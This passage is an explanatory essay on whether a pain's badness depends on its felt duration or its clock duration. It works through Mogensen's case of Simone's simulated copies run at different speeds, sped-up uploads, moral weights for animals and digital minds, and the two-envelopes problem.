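# Simulated minds run at different speeds, and whether they show that felt duration is what matters

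## What is the difference between how long a pain feels and how long it lasts?

Philosophers who study welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it, disagree about what makes a long pain worse than a short one. Suppose a woman has two equally severe headaches, one that lasts an hour and one that lasts two. The second is worse for her, and the reason could be that it lasted an hour longer by the clock or that it felt longer to her. The distinction matters little for ordinary headaches, because a pain that lasts twice as long generally feels longer too. It matters more for minds in which felt duration and clock duration might differ greatly, such as those of small, fast-living animals, or of people simulated on computers that could run through the same lifetime of experiences in an hour or in decades.

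### Objective, felt and judged duration

The objective duration of a pain is how long it lasts by an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer. Its felt duration is how long it feels while she is having it. Its judged duration is how long she thinks it lasted, which is easily confused with felt duration. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses an example to separate belief from feeling. A woman is in pain for six minutes, but before, during and ever after, she believes that it lasts no more than five. Her false belief doesn't make the six minutes of pain any less bad. If her sense of time could make the pain better or worse, the difference would have to lie in the experience itself.

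Psychologists have some evidence that people's feeling of how fast time is passing can vary independently of their beliefs about how long something lasted. Mogensen cites experiments by Sylvie Droit-Volet, John Wearden and others in which people's reports of time passing slowly or quickly were unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, at least for sounds of up to half a minute, though the two were related for longer periods. Mogensen (2023), in a working paper also titled *Welfare and Felt Duration*, adds that people with depression tend to feel time dragging, yet their estimates of duration do not differ significantly from other people's. A weakness of this evidence is that it relies on what people say. Wearden and colleagues argue that someone who reports that time flew has often just looked at a clock and found it later than expected, without having felt time pass quickly.

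When people report that time seemed to slow down or speed up, they are comparing a moment with their own normal state, so their reports are a poor guide to differences between minds. Time presumably seems to pass at a normal speed to a hummingbird, and would to a digital mind on a very fast computer. Mogensen proposes identifying the psychological variables whose changes make time seem to slow down or speed up for one person, then asking whether the normal levels of those variables differ between kinds of mind. Philosophers disagree about which variables these are.

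Pain is the standard example of a valenced experience, a conscious experience that feels good or bad. Mogensen expects conclusions about pain to carry over to pleasure. The dispute about duration concerns phenomenal welfare, the part of a life's welfare that depends only on what the experiences in it are like. It does not require hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain contribute to welfare. A person whose friends secretly despise her may be worse off for it even if she never finds out, but her phenomenal welfare is the same as it would have been with loyal friends because her experiences are the same.

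### Two ways to add up a pain

Write i(t) for the intensity of a pain at clock time t, and let the pain run from time 0 to time T. On the objective-duration view, the pain's total badness is its intensity added up over clock time:

total badness = ∫₀ᵀ i(t) dt

This is the standard formula in the economics and psychology of pleasure. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) derived it from three axioms, assuming that differences in momentary pleasure can be measured. The first is that adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad does not change the total. The second is that improving a moment never lowers the total. The third is that if one episode is better than another, it stays better when both improve by the same amount for an equally long time. The proof gives no reason to prefer clock time to felt time, because someone who took "equally long" to mean equally long in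 felt time could derive the rival formula by the same reasoning.

That formula needs one more quantity, r(t), the rate of felt time. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, defines such a rate as the number of units of felt time that pass per unit of clock time. Let r equal 1 for a person in an ordinary waking state. On the felt-duration view:

total badness = ∫₀ᵀ i(t) · r(t) dt

Jason Schukraft uses essentially this measure in a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares the welfare of different species. Schukraft treats the quality of an experience as the product of its valence, intensity and subjective rate.

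When r stays at 1 the two formulas agree. They can disagree sharply when it does not. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a plain-language summary of the argument, Mogensen describes a choice between a pain that feels longer but is objectively shorter and one that feels shorter but is objectively longer. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

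| | Clock minutes | Intensity | Rate of felt time | Total over clock time | Total over felt time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain A | 60 | 5 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Pain B | 40 | 5 | 2 | 200 | 400 |

On the objective-duration view, A is 50% worse than B, but on the felt-duration view, B is a third worse than A. A busy person might still have a reason to pick B, since it leaves more of the day for other things, but that reason has nothing to do with how bad the pain is.

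An early version of the second formula appears in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where the economist F. Y. Edgeworth suggested that a pleasure has three dimensions: objective time, subjective time and intensity. Edgeworth compared two states that last equally long by the clock. The first has an intensity of about three and the second about two, and the first also flows twice as fast. Multiplying gives six against two, a wider gap than intensity alone would show. Edgeworth then imagined an instrument that continuously records a person's pleasure, so that the area under its curve measures happiness. Kahneman and colleagues quote this passage as a sketch of their own idea, but they stop just before Edgeworth's remark that allowing for subjective time would require another dimension.

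Edgeworth thought the correction was probably unimportant, because a person scoring a pleasure may well combine its rate and its intensity in a single number. If people do that, multiplying their scores by r would count the rate twice. The two formulas are alternatives only if i(t) measures intensity alone.

Lee offers a simpler case for the felt-duration view. Someone must choose between two sessions of equally intense pain, each an hour long by the clock. Just before one of them, all her neural processing will double in speed, so that the hour will be subjectively like two ordinary hours. Lee thinks it is common sense to choose the other session. But Lee goes on to argue that stretches of experience have no felt length of their own for r to measure. If so, the second formula would have nothing to add up.

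The felt-duration view combines two claims. The first is that a pain that feels longer is worse, if its intensity and clock time stay the same. The second is that a pain that lasts longer by the clock is no worse, if its intensity and felt duration stay the same. Someone who thinks both kinds of duration count will accept the first claim but reject the second.

A case in Mogensen's working paper explains the choice to add up felt time moment by moment rather than ask how long the whole pain felt. Imagine a mind that remembers nothing from as little as a second ago. It is sometimes in pain for one minute and sometimes for two, and it cannot tell the difference. Two minutes are surely still worse for it. A defender of felt duration can agree if the felt duration of a long pain is the sum of the felt durations of its short parts, because the sufferer then doesn't need to be aware of how long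 the whole pain lasts.

In the 2023 paper, though not in the version published in 2025, Mogensen gives some credence to the idea that neither felt duration nor clock duration matters fundamentally. A pain's length might normally indicate some deeper property that makes it bad and that has essentially nothing to do with time, just as a tyre's age indicates its wear only because older tyres have usually rolled further. Mogensen does not say what this property would be. But if there could be one, an argument that clock time is irrelevant would not by itself show that felt time is what matters.

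### Does relativity abolish objective duration?

According to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about how much time separates two events, and the start and end of a headache are two events. This might suggest that a headache has no objective duration at all. Mogensen's answer is to identify objective duration with proper time, the time that an ideal clock records as it travels with the sufferer from the first event to the second. Geometrically, it is the length of the sufferer's path through spacetime. Observers who disagree about almost every other measurement of time will agree about this one. If the sufferer moves at a constant speed v relative to an observer, and c is the speed of light, then:

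proper time = observer's time × √(1 − v²/c²)

Suppose a traveller passes the Earth at 80 per cent of the speed of light and has a headache that lasts 60 minutes by the ship's clock. Observers on Earth find that it lasts 100 minutes by their clocks. They can multiply 100 by 0.6, the square root of 1 − 0.8², to calculate that the ship's clock recorded 60 minutes.

The traveller feels as much time pass per minute of proper time as anyone at home, so r stays at 1 and the two formulas give the same total. Seen from Earth, the traveller's brain seems to run slowly, but the ship's clock slows by exactly the same factor. Schukraft's report also includes the observation that travel near the speed of light does not alter a creature's subjective experience of time. Speeding up a simulated mind is different because the simulation gets through more steps for each tick of a clock beside the computer, though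 the computer and the clock share the same proper time.

### Would a simulation feel anything?

Cases about simulated people assume that a sufficiently detailed digital simulation of a brain would be conscious. For the sake of argument, Mogensen accepts this in the form of substrate neutrality, the view that the physical basis of consciousness need not be any particular material, so silicon could serve as well as nerve cells.

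Many researchers reject that assumption. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies fourteen objections to digital consciousness or to computational functionalism, the view that computational organization determines consciousness. Some of the objections would leave conscious computers possible, while the strongest would rule them out. The paper's four authors disagree about how good the objections are. One objection is that physical time constrains conscious experience. If a process has to unfold at roughly the right speed to be conscious, then speeding up or slowing down a simulated person could change their experience or end it.

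The question of duration remains even if digital minds cannot be conscious. Lee's sped-up brain is an ordinary biological one, and Mogensen notes that similar arguments could use biological minds that pass through the same physical states at different speeds, although such cases are harder to imagine and describe.

### Why felt duration looks like the right measure

It seems that we should assess a person's welfare from her own standpoint, an idea for which Mogensen cites the philosophers Peter Railton and Connie Rosati. A pain is bad for someone because of what it is like for her, and she may not be able to see a clock. It is natural to conclude that a pain is worse for her if it feels longer. The novelist Terry Pratchett applied this idea to the mayfly, which lives for a day as an adult. He suggested that if an hour seems like a century to a mayfly, its life is not short in the way that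 matters.

The appeal to a person's standpoint supports the felt-duration view less than it first appears to. The woman who thinks her six minutes of pain lasted five misjudges its length from her own standpoint, and the mistake does not make her better off. The objective-duration view also gives considerable weight to how things are for the sufferer, since the intensity in its formula is the intensity she feels. It uses clock time only to measure how long she feels it.

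Defenders of felt duration often compare it with intensity. Two people can receive the same electric shock and suffer differently, and Schukraft argues that what matters morally is how bad the shock feels, not its strength as a stimulus. By analogy, what matters about a pain's duration should be how long it feels, not how long it lasts. Mogensen replies in a plain-language summary that when someone touches a hot stove, the intensity of the burning sensation matters more than the temperature of the metal, and the time the sensation lasts matters more than the time her hand spends on the stove. But a clock can measure how long the sensation lasts. A true parallel to the felt-duration view would have to distinguish how intense a sensation seems from how intense it is, and Mogensen doubts that this distinction makes sense. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum,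 makes the related objection that the comparison ignores the possibility that time matters because it measures how much of an experience there is.

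## How does the thought experiment go, and what is it used to show?

Simulated minds have become the usual test case for whether felt duration or clock duration matters, because a programmer could speed up or slow down such a mind just by changing the speed of the computer.

### An upload that runs a thousand times faster than a brain

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give an early version of the case in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter that was circulating by 2011. They describe uploading, a hypothetical technology for copying a mind from a brain onto a computer. A scan records the brain's neurons and their connections in fine detail, perhaps destroying the brain. A powerful computer then runs the whole system as a program, using descriptions from neuroscience of how each type of component behaves.

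Suppose that such a program, an upload, is conscious, runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, and watches the world through a video camera. If someone drops a coffee mug, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug is falling. One second on the clock is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, of the upload's own time.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish the upload's speedup from a mistaken sense of time, such as thinking that it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two. Cocaine may make someone's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than actually has. They doubt that the drug changes the speed of the brain's basic computations much, and think it more likely that the brain jumps from thought to thought and spends less time on each. In the upload, by contrast, every step of the processing runs a thousand times faster.

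Schukraft makes a similar distinction in the report for Rethink Priorities. A boring day seems to pass slowly, but other people do not appear to move in slow motion and a favourite song does not sound slower. Schukraft calls this an illusory difference. In a veridical difference, the number of subjective moments per unit of clock time really changes. Schukraft says that only veridical differences affect the moral value of events, and suggests telling the two kinds apart by asking whether a difference is morally relevant. Using cases sorted this way as evidence that felt duration matters would be circular, because the sorting already relies on that claim.

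The upload raises practical questions that human life does not. Suppose a court sentences it to four years in prison. Four calendar years would be 4,000 years for the upload, while four years of its own time would be over in about a day and a half. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast AI's pain than a human's. Suppose one technician has to treat both, and each treatment takes a minute. If the upload goes first, the human waits one minute, but if the human goes first, the upload waits a minute by the clock, which is nearly 17 hours of its own time.

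Many readers will feel that the upload should go first. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Principle of Subjective Rate of Time supports this answer: where the duration of an experience matters in itself, its subjective duration is what counts. They say they are not arguing for the principle. They use the case to argue that ordinary moral rules do not settle the matter, because subjective time varies so little among humans that nobody has needed a rule about it.

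The prison example is also a poor test of the principle. Someone who lives through 4,000 years of prison has far more experiences than someone who lives through four, and probably suffers kinds of loneliness and despair that the shorter sentence would never produce. These differences could make the longer sentence worse even if felt duration didn't matter in itself. A better test would keep the experiences the same and change only the speed.

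### The same steps at any speed

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, quoted the upload passage in October 2011 to open a discussion on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. In *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) wondered whether the rate of emotion might also differ between animal species. In March 2012 Pablo Stafforini raised a cleaner case, in which the same program runs on computers of different speeds. He suggested that for hedonistic utilitarians, who count only pleasure and pain, the computation ultimately matters, not its speed. On this view, a faster computer would make the experience denser but wouldn't change the amount of pain in it.

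Tomasik agreed within hours. On his view, if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running it in a second is as good as running it in a minute. The faster computer could also repeat the algorithm 60 times in that minute, and would then produce 60 times as much happiness. His answer therefore fits the judgement that a fast upload's pain is more urgent, because the upload gets through more steps while it waits.

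Stafforini uses "subjective duration" differently from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Stafforini wrote that changing the speed would alter the "subjective duration" of the experience but not the quantity of pain, so on this usage subjective duration doesn't determine how bad the pain is. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would say that the two runs have the same subjective duration but different objective durations. The disagreement may be only verbal, but it shows that someone can think speed is irrelevant because they count computational steps, without having any view about how long an experience feels.

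### Simone and her copies

Mogensen gives the fullest version of the case. Doctors scatter nanoprobes throughout the nervous system of a newborn girl called Simone. The probes record all her neural activity, down to the level of molecules, until she dies. People then use the recordings to build a digital simulation of that activity. If the simulation is detailed enough, and if consciousness does not depend on any particular material, each run should create a new person who has exactly the experiences Simone had.

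The operators run the simulation many times and change the hardware's clock speed between runs, so some runs finish in less than an hour and others take decades. Every run simulates the same neural processing with the same computations, and each simulated life feels the same from the inside.

Unlike Bostrom and Yudkowsky's upload, the copies have no live view of the outside world. A fast copy with a camera would see falling mugs hang in the air, which Simone never saw, so its experiences would no longer match hers. Everything a copy sees and hears has to come from the simulation, at the same speed as its thoughts. The copies are also separate people, so nobody has to remember one run while living through another. The question is how good each life is for the person who lives it.

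Mogensen compares only the phenomenal welfare of these lives. Some theories also tie welfare to getting what one wants. In an online exchange with Mogensen, a commenter named Michael imagined two people with the same preferences who live almost identical lives over the same period, except that one has twice the subjective rate of experience. Michael thought the faster rate would make little difference on such a theory, since it does not make a wish to get married twice as important. Simone's case is about how her experiences feel, and speed seems most likely to matter there, if it matters at all.

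Many people find it very natural to think that the speed of a run makes no difference to the phenomenal welfare of the person in it. Mogensen sets out the argument from this intuition to the felt-duration view as an inference to the best explanation, with two steps:

1. Simone and each of her copies have the same phenomenal welfare, whatever the speed of the run. This is the equal-value claim.
2. The felt-duration view is the best explanation of the equal-value claim.

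The second step depends on the contrast between clock duration and felt duration. The clock duration of each of Simone's pains changes enormously from run to run, so if her copies' welfare stays the same, clock duration does not seem to be what matters. Felt duration seems to stay the same, because every run feels just like the others.

A short calculation makes the contrast exact. Let s be a point in Simone's original life, let v(s) be how good or bad she feels at that point, with pains counted as negative, and let L be the length of her life. In a run at k times the original speed, a stretch of her life of length ds takes only ds/k by the clock. Adding up over clock time gives:

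total on the objective-duration view = (1/k) × ∫₀ᴸ v(s) ds

If the rate of felt time rises in proportion to the speed, then r = k, and the speed cancels out:

total on the felt-duration view = ∫₀ᴸ v(s) · k · (ds/k) = ∫₀ᴸ v(s) ds

On the objective-duration view, running the copy at half speed doubles the total, which makes the run twice as good for the copy if Simone's life felt good on balance and twice as bad if it felt bad. On the felt-duration view, every run has the same total, as the equal-value claim requires. This doesn't prove the felt-duration view, because any other measure that stays the same across runs, such as Tomasik's count of steps, would also fit the claim.

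Mogensen nevertheless grants the second step for the sake of argument and disputes the equal-value claim. The copies cannot tell the runs apart, and every run carries out the same computation, but Mogensen argues that neither fact is a good reason to accept the claim.

Michael proposed a version without computers, in which two identical brains go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other. He held that any plausible theory would give both brains the same hedonic value. Mogensen replied that he had argued only that one particular reason for thinking so was a bad one, not that the claim was false. Someone who finds the equal-value claim obvious can therefore still believe it despite Mogensen's objections, but will have to rely on the intuition itself.

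### Ten minutes of agony in less than a millisecond

Numbers make the intuition easier to assess. Suppose Simone lived for 80 years, or about 701,000 hours, and spent ten minutes of her life in agony. The table compares the badness of those ten minutes across three runs, with their badness at the original speed set to 1.

| Length of run | Speed | Clock duration of the agony | Badness on the objective-duration view | Badness on the felt-duration view |
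|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 1 | 10 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 20 years | 4 | 2.5 minutes | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 hour | about 701,000 | 0.86 milliseconds | about 0.0000014 | 1 |

The result for the one-hour run is hard to accept. If agony is a thousand times as intense as a mild headache, then on the objective-duration view, the agony in the one-hour run is no worse than a mild headache that lasts less than a second in an ordinary person. Yet the copy goes through everything Simone went through. She begs for the pain to stop, wonders whether it ever will, and dreads its return for years of her simulated life.

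Slowing the simulation down produces an equally strange result. Suppose the operators stretch one second of agony over a year. A year contains about 31.5 million seconds, so on the objective-duration view the pain becomes about 31.5 million times worse, as bad as a year of unbroken agony for someone living at ordinary speed. But the copy barely has time to notice the pain, and could not finish the thought that it was going on for a long time.

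If the copy's agony really fills the year, anyone who checked on her at any time between January and December would be right to say she was in agony at that moment. This counts against the felt-duration view, and it sounds callous to reply that her pain amounts to only a second. On that view, though, stopping the simulation in January instead of December would spare her less than a second of felt suffering. Someone who could stop it without giving anything up should do so, but would have no more reason to hurry than if the whole pain were about to last one second.

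The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020) describes a paradox about pleasure. Enjoying something for ten minutes has about twice the hedonic value of enjoying it for five. But slowing a person's whole life by a factor of two would make a five-minute pleasure last ten minutes, and that should not change its hedonic value. Pruss once thought the paradox might disappear if time came in discrete moments, but he now thinks this would make it worse, because the slowed-down pleasure would contain twice as many pleasant moments and so ought to be worth twice as much.

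The felt-duration view can accept both the judgement that ten minutes of pleasure are worth twice as much as five and the judgement about the slowed-down life. People who make the first judgement are normally thinking of a mind that runs at a constant speed, and in that case the felt-duration and objective-duration views agree. They disagree only about the slowed-down life, and the judgement about that case favours felt duration. A defender of objective duration has to reject that judgement, and so needs to explain why it seems so compelling.

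### How much would a fast mind's pain count?

The answer would affect how much weight people should give digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom observe that computer clock speeds are millions of times higher than the firing rates of human neurons. They think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. If such a mind fits thousands of subjective years into one calendar year, it seems to them that subjective time is the right measure of the well-being it gains from a longer life. They don't argue for this, but cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had declined to argue for it.

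Speed is only part of Shulman and Bostrom's case that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, which they define as beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might also qualify because they take few resources to copy and keep alive, or because engineers can give them longer and more intense pleasures than humans have. As Mogensen reads them, these considerations together support the conclusion that digital minds could have the vast majority of all future well-being. That conclusion could be true even if a mind's speed made no difference to its well-being.

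It might also survive for a less obvious reason. Faster minds need more hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would at first take close to double the hardware. Suppose the hardware needed is exactly proportional to speed. The owner of a data centre could then run one happy mind at a thousand times human speed, or a thousand happy minds at human speed. On the felt-duration view, the options are equally good, since each produces a thousand felt hours of happiness per clock hour. On the objective-duration view, the thousand slower minds are a thousand times better. A million minds at a thousandth of human speed would be better still, if the owner had enough memory to store them. Rejecting the felt-duration view would therefore make fast minds less important and give people a reason to prefer many slow ones, but it would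 not necessarily make digital welfare less important overall.

Some experts expect digital welfare to grow quickly. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, though they think the sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. The median forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds' collective welfare capacity could equal that of a billion humans. Most respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries, defined as digital minds with more than a thousand times a human's welfare capacity, would contribute much to the total within ten years.

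*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) reports that the survey asked about welfare capacity at a given time, which makes the question of duration hard to avoid. On the felt-duration view, a humanlike mind that runs 2,000 times faster than a brain can have 2,000 times as much well-being per clock hour, which would seem to make it a super-beneficiary, but on the objective-duration view its speed gives it no advantage.

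People who compare animal species face a smaller version of the problem. Schukraft estimated a probability of about 70 per cent that species differ in morally relevant ways in their subjective experience of time. Schukraft's report for Rethink Priorities gives songbirds and honeybees two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans, and puts the whole range across species at no more than a hundredfold. Mogensen prefers a probability of 10 to 30 per cent, though he does not regard that range as stable or especially well considered. He is more sceptical than Schukraft that variation in rates of experience matters morally, but no more sceptical that such variation exists between animals.

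Even a fairly low probability could have large effects when the difference in speed is large. Suppose someone gives 20 per cent credence to the felt-duration view and 80 per cent to the objective-duration view. A human and a mind that runs a thousand times faster are both in equally intense pain for an hour by the clock. On the felt-duration view the fast mind's hour is as bad as 1,000 human hours, and on the objective-duration view it is as bad as one. The expected badness of the fast mind's hour, measured in human hours, is:

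0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 200.8

The same person could use the fast mind's hour as the unit instead. A human hour is then worth a thousandth of a unit on the felt-duration view and one unit on the objective-duration view:

0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8002

If a human hour is worth about 0.8 of a fast mind's hour, the fast mind's hour is worth about 1.25 human hours (1/0.8002). The credences and the two views are unchanged, but the answer has fallen from about 201 to 1.25. The table repeats both calculations for the ends of Mogensen's range and for Schukraft's 70 per cent. Those figures were about animals, so they serve here only as examples of low and high credence.

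| Credence in the felt-duration view | Human hours per fast-mind hour, with the human hour as unit | Human hours per fast-mind hour, with the fast mind's hour as unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.9 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 200.8 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 300.7 | 1.43 |
| 70% | 700.3 | 3.33 |

The choice of unit makes more difference than the disagreement between Mogensen and Schukraft, and it matters even more at higher speeds. For a mind that runs a million times faster than a brain, 20 per cent credence gives about 200,000 human hours on the first method but still gives 1.25 on the second.

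### Why the choice of unit matters

Tomasik discusses the same difficulty in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. Two elephants and one human are about to be in pain, and someone can spare either the elephants or the human. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. The person gives 50 per cent credence to counting every animal equally and 50 per cent to weighting each by its neurons. If the human's value is set at 1, the two elephants together are worth 2 on the first view and 0.5 on the second, which averages 1.25, so helping the elephants seems better. If the two elephants' combined value is set at 1 instead, the human is worth 0.5 on the first view and 2 on the second, which also averages 1.25, so helping the human seems better.

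The name comes from a puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as the other, and a person who has picked one may swap. The other envelope is equally likely to hold half or twice as much, so swapping seems to offer an average of 1.25 times the amount in hand. But the same reasoning would then favour swapping back. On one diagnosis, which Shiller (2024) explains in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, the mistake is to treat "the amount in my envelope" as a fixed unit. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, that amount is $20 in one case and $10 in the other. A person holding the $20 would lose $10 by swapping, and a person holding the $10 would gain $10, so on average swapping makes no difference.

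If the value of a human hour of pain is fixed, the value of a fast mind's hour of pain also depends on which view is true. It is worth 1,000 human hours on the felt-duration view and one on the objective-duration view. Setting the fast mind's hour to 1 on both views hides that difference and instead reduces the human hour to 1/1,000 on the felt-duration view. But someone who thinks the fast mind's hour is fixed can make the same objection to using the human hour as the unit.

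The mathematics does not say which of them is right. Write F for the badness of the fast mind's hour, H for that of the human hour, and E for the expected value. Whenever the ratio between them is uncertain:

E[F/H] > 1 / E[H/F]

In the example, the left side is about 201 and the right side is about 1.25. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules (2024) shows that the methods disagree because of an inequality of this form, then argues for fixing the human unit. People know how bad suffering is from their own experience, and learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would not change how bad their own suffering seems to them. They are unsure how far other beings have something similar. Shiller makes the same point by arguing that a migraine should feel no better or worse to someone who learns the true ratio between human and chicken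 suffering.

If this argument applies to simulated minds, the right answer is 201. St. Jules means it to cover artificial systems as well as animals. But the argument works best when the uncertainty is factual, such as how much pain a chicken can feel. A person might know exactly how fast a simulated mind runs and what it experiences at every step, and still be unsure whether felt duration or clock duration makes its pain worse. That looks like uncertainty about what to value. Tomasik thinks expected values can handle factual uncertainty but not moral uncertainty, because different moral views share no common scale. Shiller avoids this problem by assuming a single moral theory, but would not straightforwardly extend the method to non-biological systems.

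One reply is that the two views give the same total for an hour of pain in an ordinary human, so the human hour could serve as their common scale. But they agree only because the rate of felt time was set at 1 for humans. A philosopher who ran a thousand times faster could set its own rate at 1 and begin from its own experience of pain, as St. Jules recommends. With the same 20 per cent credence, it would conclude that its hour of pain was worth only 1.25 human hours, while human philosophers would conclude that it was worth 201. St. Jules accepts that the method could leave moral agents with disagreements they cannot resolve, and finds this no more objectionable than other disagreements about what matters.

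Tomasik prefers imagining a moral parliament to averaging across moral views. Each view has a faction in the parliament, and the factions bargain over how to use a person's resources. A donor with 20 per cent credence in the felt-duration view might let that faction direct about a fifth of the budget. The faction could spend its share on relieving pain in fast minds, and the donor would not have to decide how many human hours an hour for a fast mind is worth.

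## If the person cannot tell the runs apart, must they be equally good or bad?

Many people who find the equal-value claim obvious give the same reason for it. A copy of Simone has no way of telling whether her life takes an hour or eighty years, so it is hard to see how the difference could make her life better or worse for her. Mogensen sets this reason out as an argument with two premises:

1. The experiences of Simone and her copies are subjectively indistinguishable, whatever the speed of the run.
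2. Subjectively indistinguishable experiences contribute equally to phenomenal welfare.

If both premises are true, so is the equal-value claim. The second premise, the indistinguishability principle, covers every possible experience, so a single pair of indistinguishable experiences that differ in value would refute it, even if the mind that had them was nothing like Simone's.

### What it takes to tell two experiences apart

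The everyday sense of "indistinguishable" is too loose for the argument. Suppose Ana is in pain for six minutes. Beth is in pain for only one minute, but throughout that minute she has false memories of being in pain for the previous five. By the end, neither can tell from what she feels and seems to remember whether she has had Ana's experience or Beth's. If that were enough to make the experiences indistinguishable, the principle would imply that they are equally bad. But Beth had five minutes less pain, and Mogensen thinks her experience is clearly not as bad as Ana's.

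Mogensen points out that the two experiences are indistinguishable only in their final minute. In the five minutes before that, Ana is in pain and Beth is not, so either of them could probably tell easily which experience she was having. A good definition of indistinguishability therefore has to cover every moment of an experience, not just how things seem at the end.

Mogensen defines two experiences as subjectively indistinguishable if, at every moment of either one, the person having it is not in a position to know that it has a feature that the other lacks at the same point. She can use only evidence that depends on what her experience is like at that moment, so a clock that she cannot see is no help. The definition concerns what she could know rather than what she notices, so two very different pains do not become indistinguishable because she is too distracted to compare them.

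Even with this definition, the principle seems to have trouble with gradual change. Suppose a dial raises a pain from nothing to agony in a thousand steps, each too small to notice. If pains that a person cannot tell apart are equally bad, then each setting is as bad as the next, so agony is no worse than no pain at all. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that there is almost nothing, not even pain, that we can always recognise when it is present. Mogensen is inclined to think this argument fails, though he regards the question as open. For the sake of argument, he grants that people can always know in principle what their experience is like. On that assumption, a person can in principle distinguish any two neighbouring settings that feel even slightly different, whether or not they notice the difference, so the dial is not a counterexample to the principle.

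### Which moments should we compare?

The definition compares two experiences "at the same point", but the meaning of that phrase is unclear when one run is much faster than the other. One option is to start identical clocks at the beginning of each run and compare the moments when they show the same time. Suppose Simone lives for 80 years and a copy's run takes 20. When both clocks show ten years, Simone is ten, while the copy is having the experiences Simone will have at forty. The copy could easily know that her experience is not that of a ten-year-old. When the clocks show twenty years, the copy's life ends, leaving nothing to compare with the remaining sixty years of Simone's life. If we match moments by the clock, then, the runs are distinguishable and the first premise is false.

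Defenders of the argument can object that this way of matching assumes that clock time is what matters, and Mogensen agrees. But he thinks they face the same problem if they match moments by felt time instead. They would then compare Simone at forty with the copy at forty, and the two could not tell their experiences apart. Someone who believes that clock time matters has no reason to accept that experiences matched in this way must be equally good or bad, so the indistinguishability principle would assume much of what the argument is supposed to establish.

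A more neutral proposal uses what mathematicians call a bijection, which pairs each moment of one experience with exactly one moment of the other, with none left over. Two experiences count as indistinguishable if there is at least one bijection on which the subject cannot tell any moment from its partner. This avoids having to decide whether partners should share a clock time or a felt time.

Simone and her copies pass this test. If a copy runs at k times the original speed, we can pair Simone's experience at age s with the copy's experience after s/k years of clock time, and the two are exactly alike. For example, if the copy runs four times as fast, Simone's experience at forty matches the copy's experience ten years into the run.

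The test also gives the right answer about Ana and Beth. Two minutes into her pain, Ana remembers two minutes of it. Beth is in pain for only one minute, but throughout it she seems to remember at least five minutes of pain. So no moment of Beth's pain can be a partner for that moment of Ana's. The experiences are therefore distinguishable, and the principle does not imply that they are equally bad.

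### One second of pain and two

Mogensen's counterexample to the neutral version uses a much simpler mind. It exists for exactly one second, feels pain of constant intensity and character throughout, and then abruptly ceases to exist. Its memory covers only the few milliseconds it needs to experience a very short stretch of time as present. Now suppose that the same mind exists for two seconds instead and feels the same pain throughout.

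Let t be the time in seconds since the shorter pain began, and pair each moment of it with a moment of the longer pain by the rule:

f(t) = 2t

Each moment u of the longer pain is paired with the moment u/2 of the shorter one, so half a second into the longer pain is paired with a quarter of a second into the shorter. This pairs the two beginnings and the two ends, and leaves out no moment of the longer pain. The pain is the same at every moment, so the mind could never tell a moment from its partner. Lee had earlier matched five minutes of uniform pain with fifteen in the same way.

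The two pains therefore count as subjectively indistinguishable, so the principle implies that they are equally bad. But it seems the two-second pain must be worse because, as Mogensen argues, it is exactly like the shorter pain at every moment and lasts twice as long.

The result looks milder than it is because the numbers are only one and two. With a large enough multiplier in place of 2, the same rule would pair one second of agony with a year of it. The principle then implies that, for a mind with no memory, a year of agony is no worse than one second of it.

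One reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* questioned whether the neutral test was a plausible account of indistinguishability. The reader parodied it with a test on which two ranges of numbers are "mathematically indistinguishable" if their members can be paired one to one. The numbers from 0 to 1 can be paired this way with the numbers from 0 to 2, a range twice as long. Mogensen replied that his test requires more than a pairing, because the subject must also be unable to tell the paired moments apart.

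That reply is correct, but the extra requirement doesn't rule out the counterexample. Every moment of a uniform pain is like every other, so any pairing of moments meets the requirement, and pairing alone ignores how long each pain lasts. The reader's worry therefore doesn't answer the counterexample to the principle as Mogensen states it. It does suggest that defenders who cannot accept that the two pains are equally bad might do better with a stricter test.

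### Could the longer pain be no worse?

Someone could try to keep the principle by accepting that, and a comment on a related puzzle offers a possible reason. *Pleasure and pain are discrete* (Pruss 2016) derived a contradiction from plausible claims about lives that run at different speeds. A commenter named IanS replied that happiness over a lifetime can only be a retrospective judgement. People experience their happiness moment by moment, but someone has to look back to add it up. The memoryless mind never looks back, so if IanS is right, a defender might say that nothing makes the second second of its pain add to the first.

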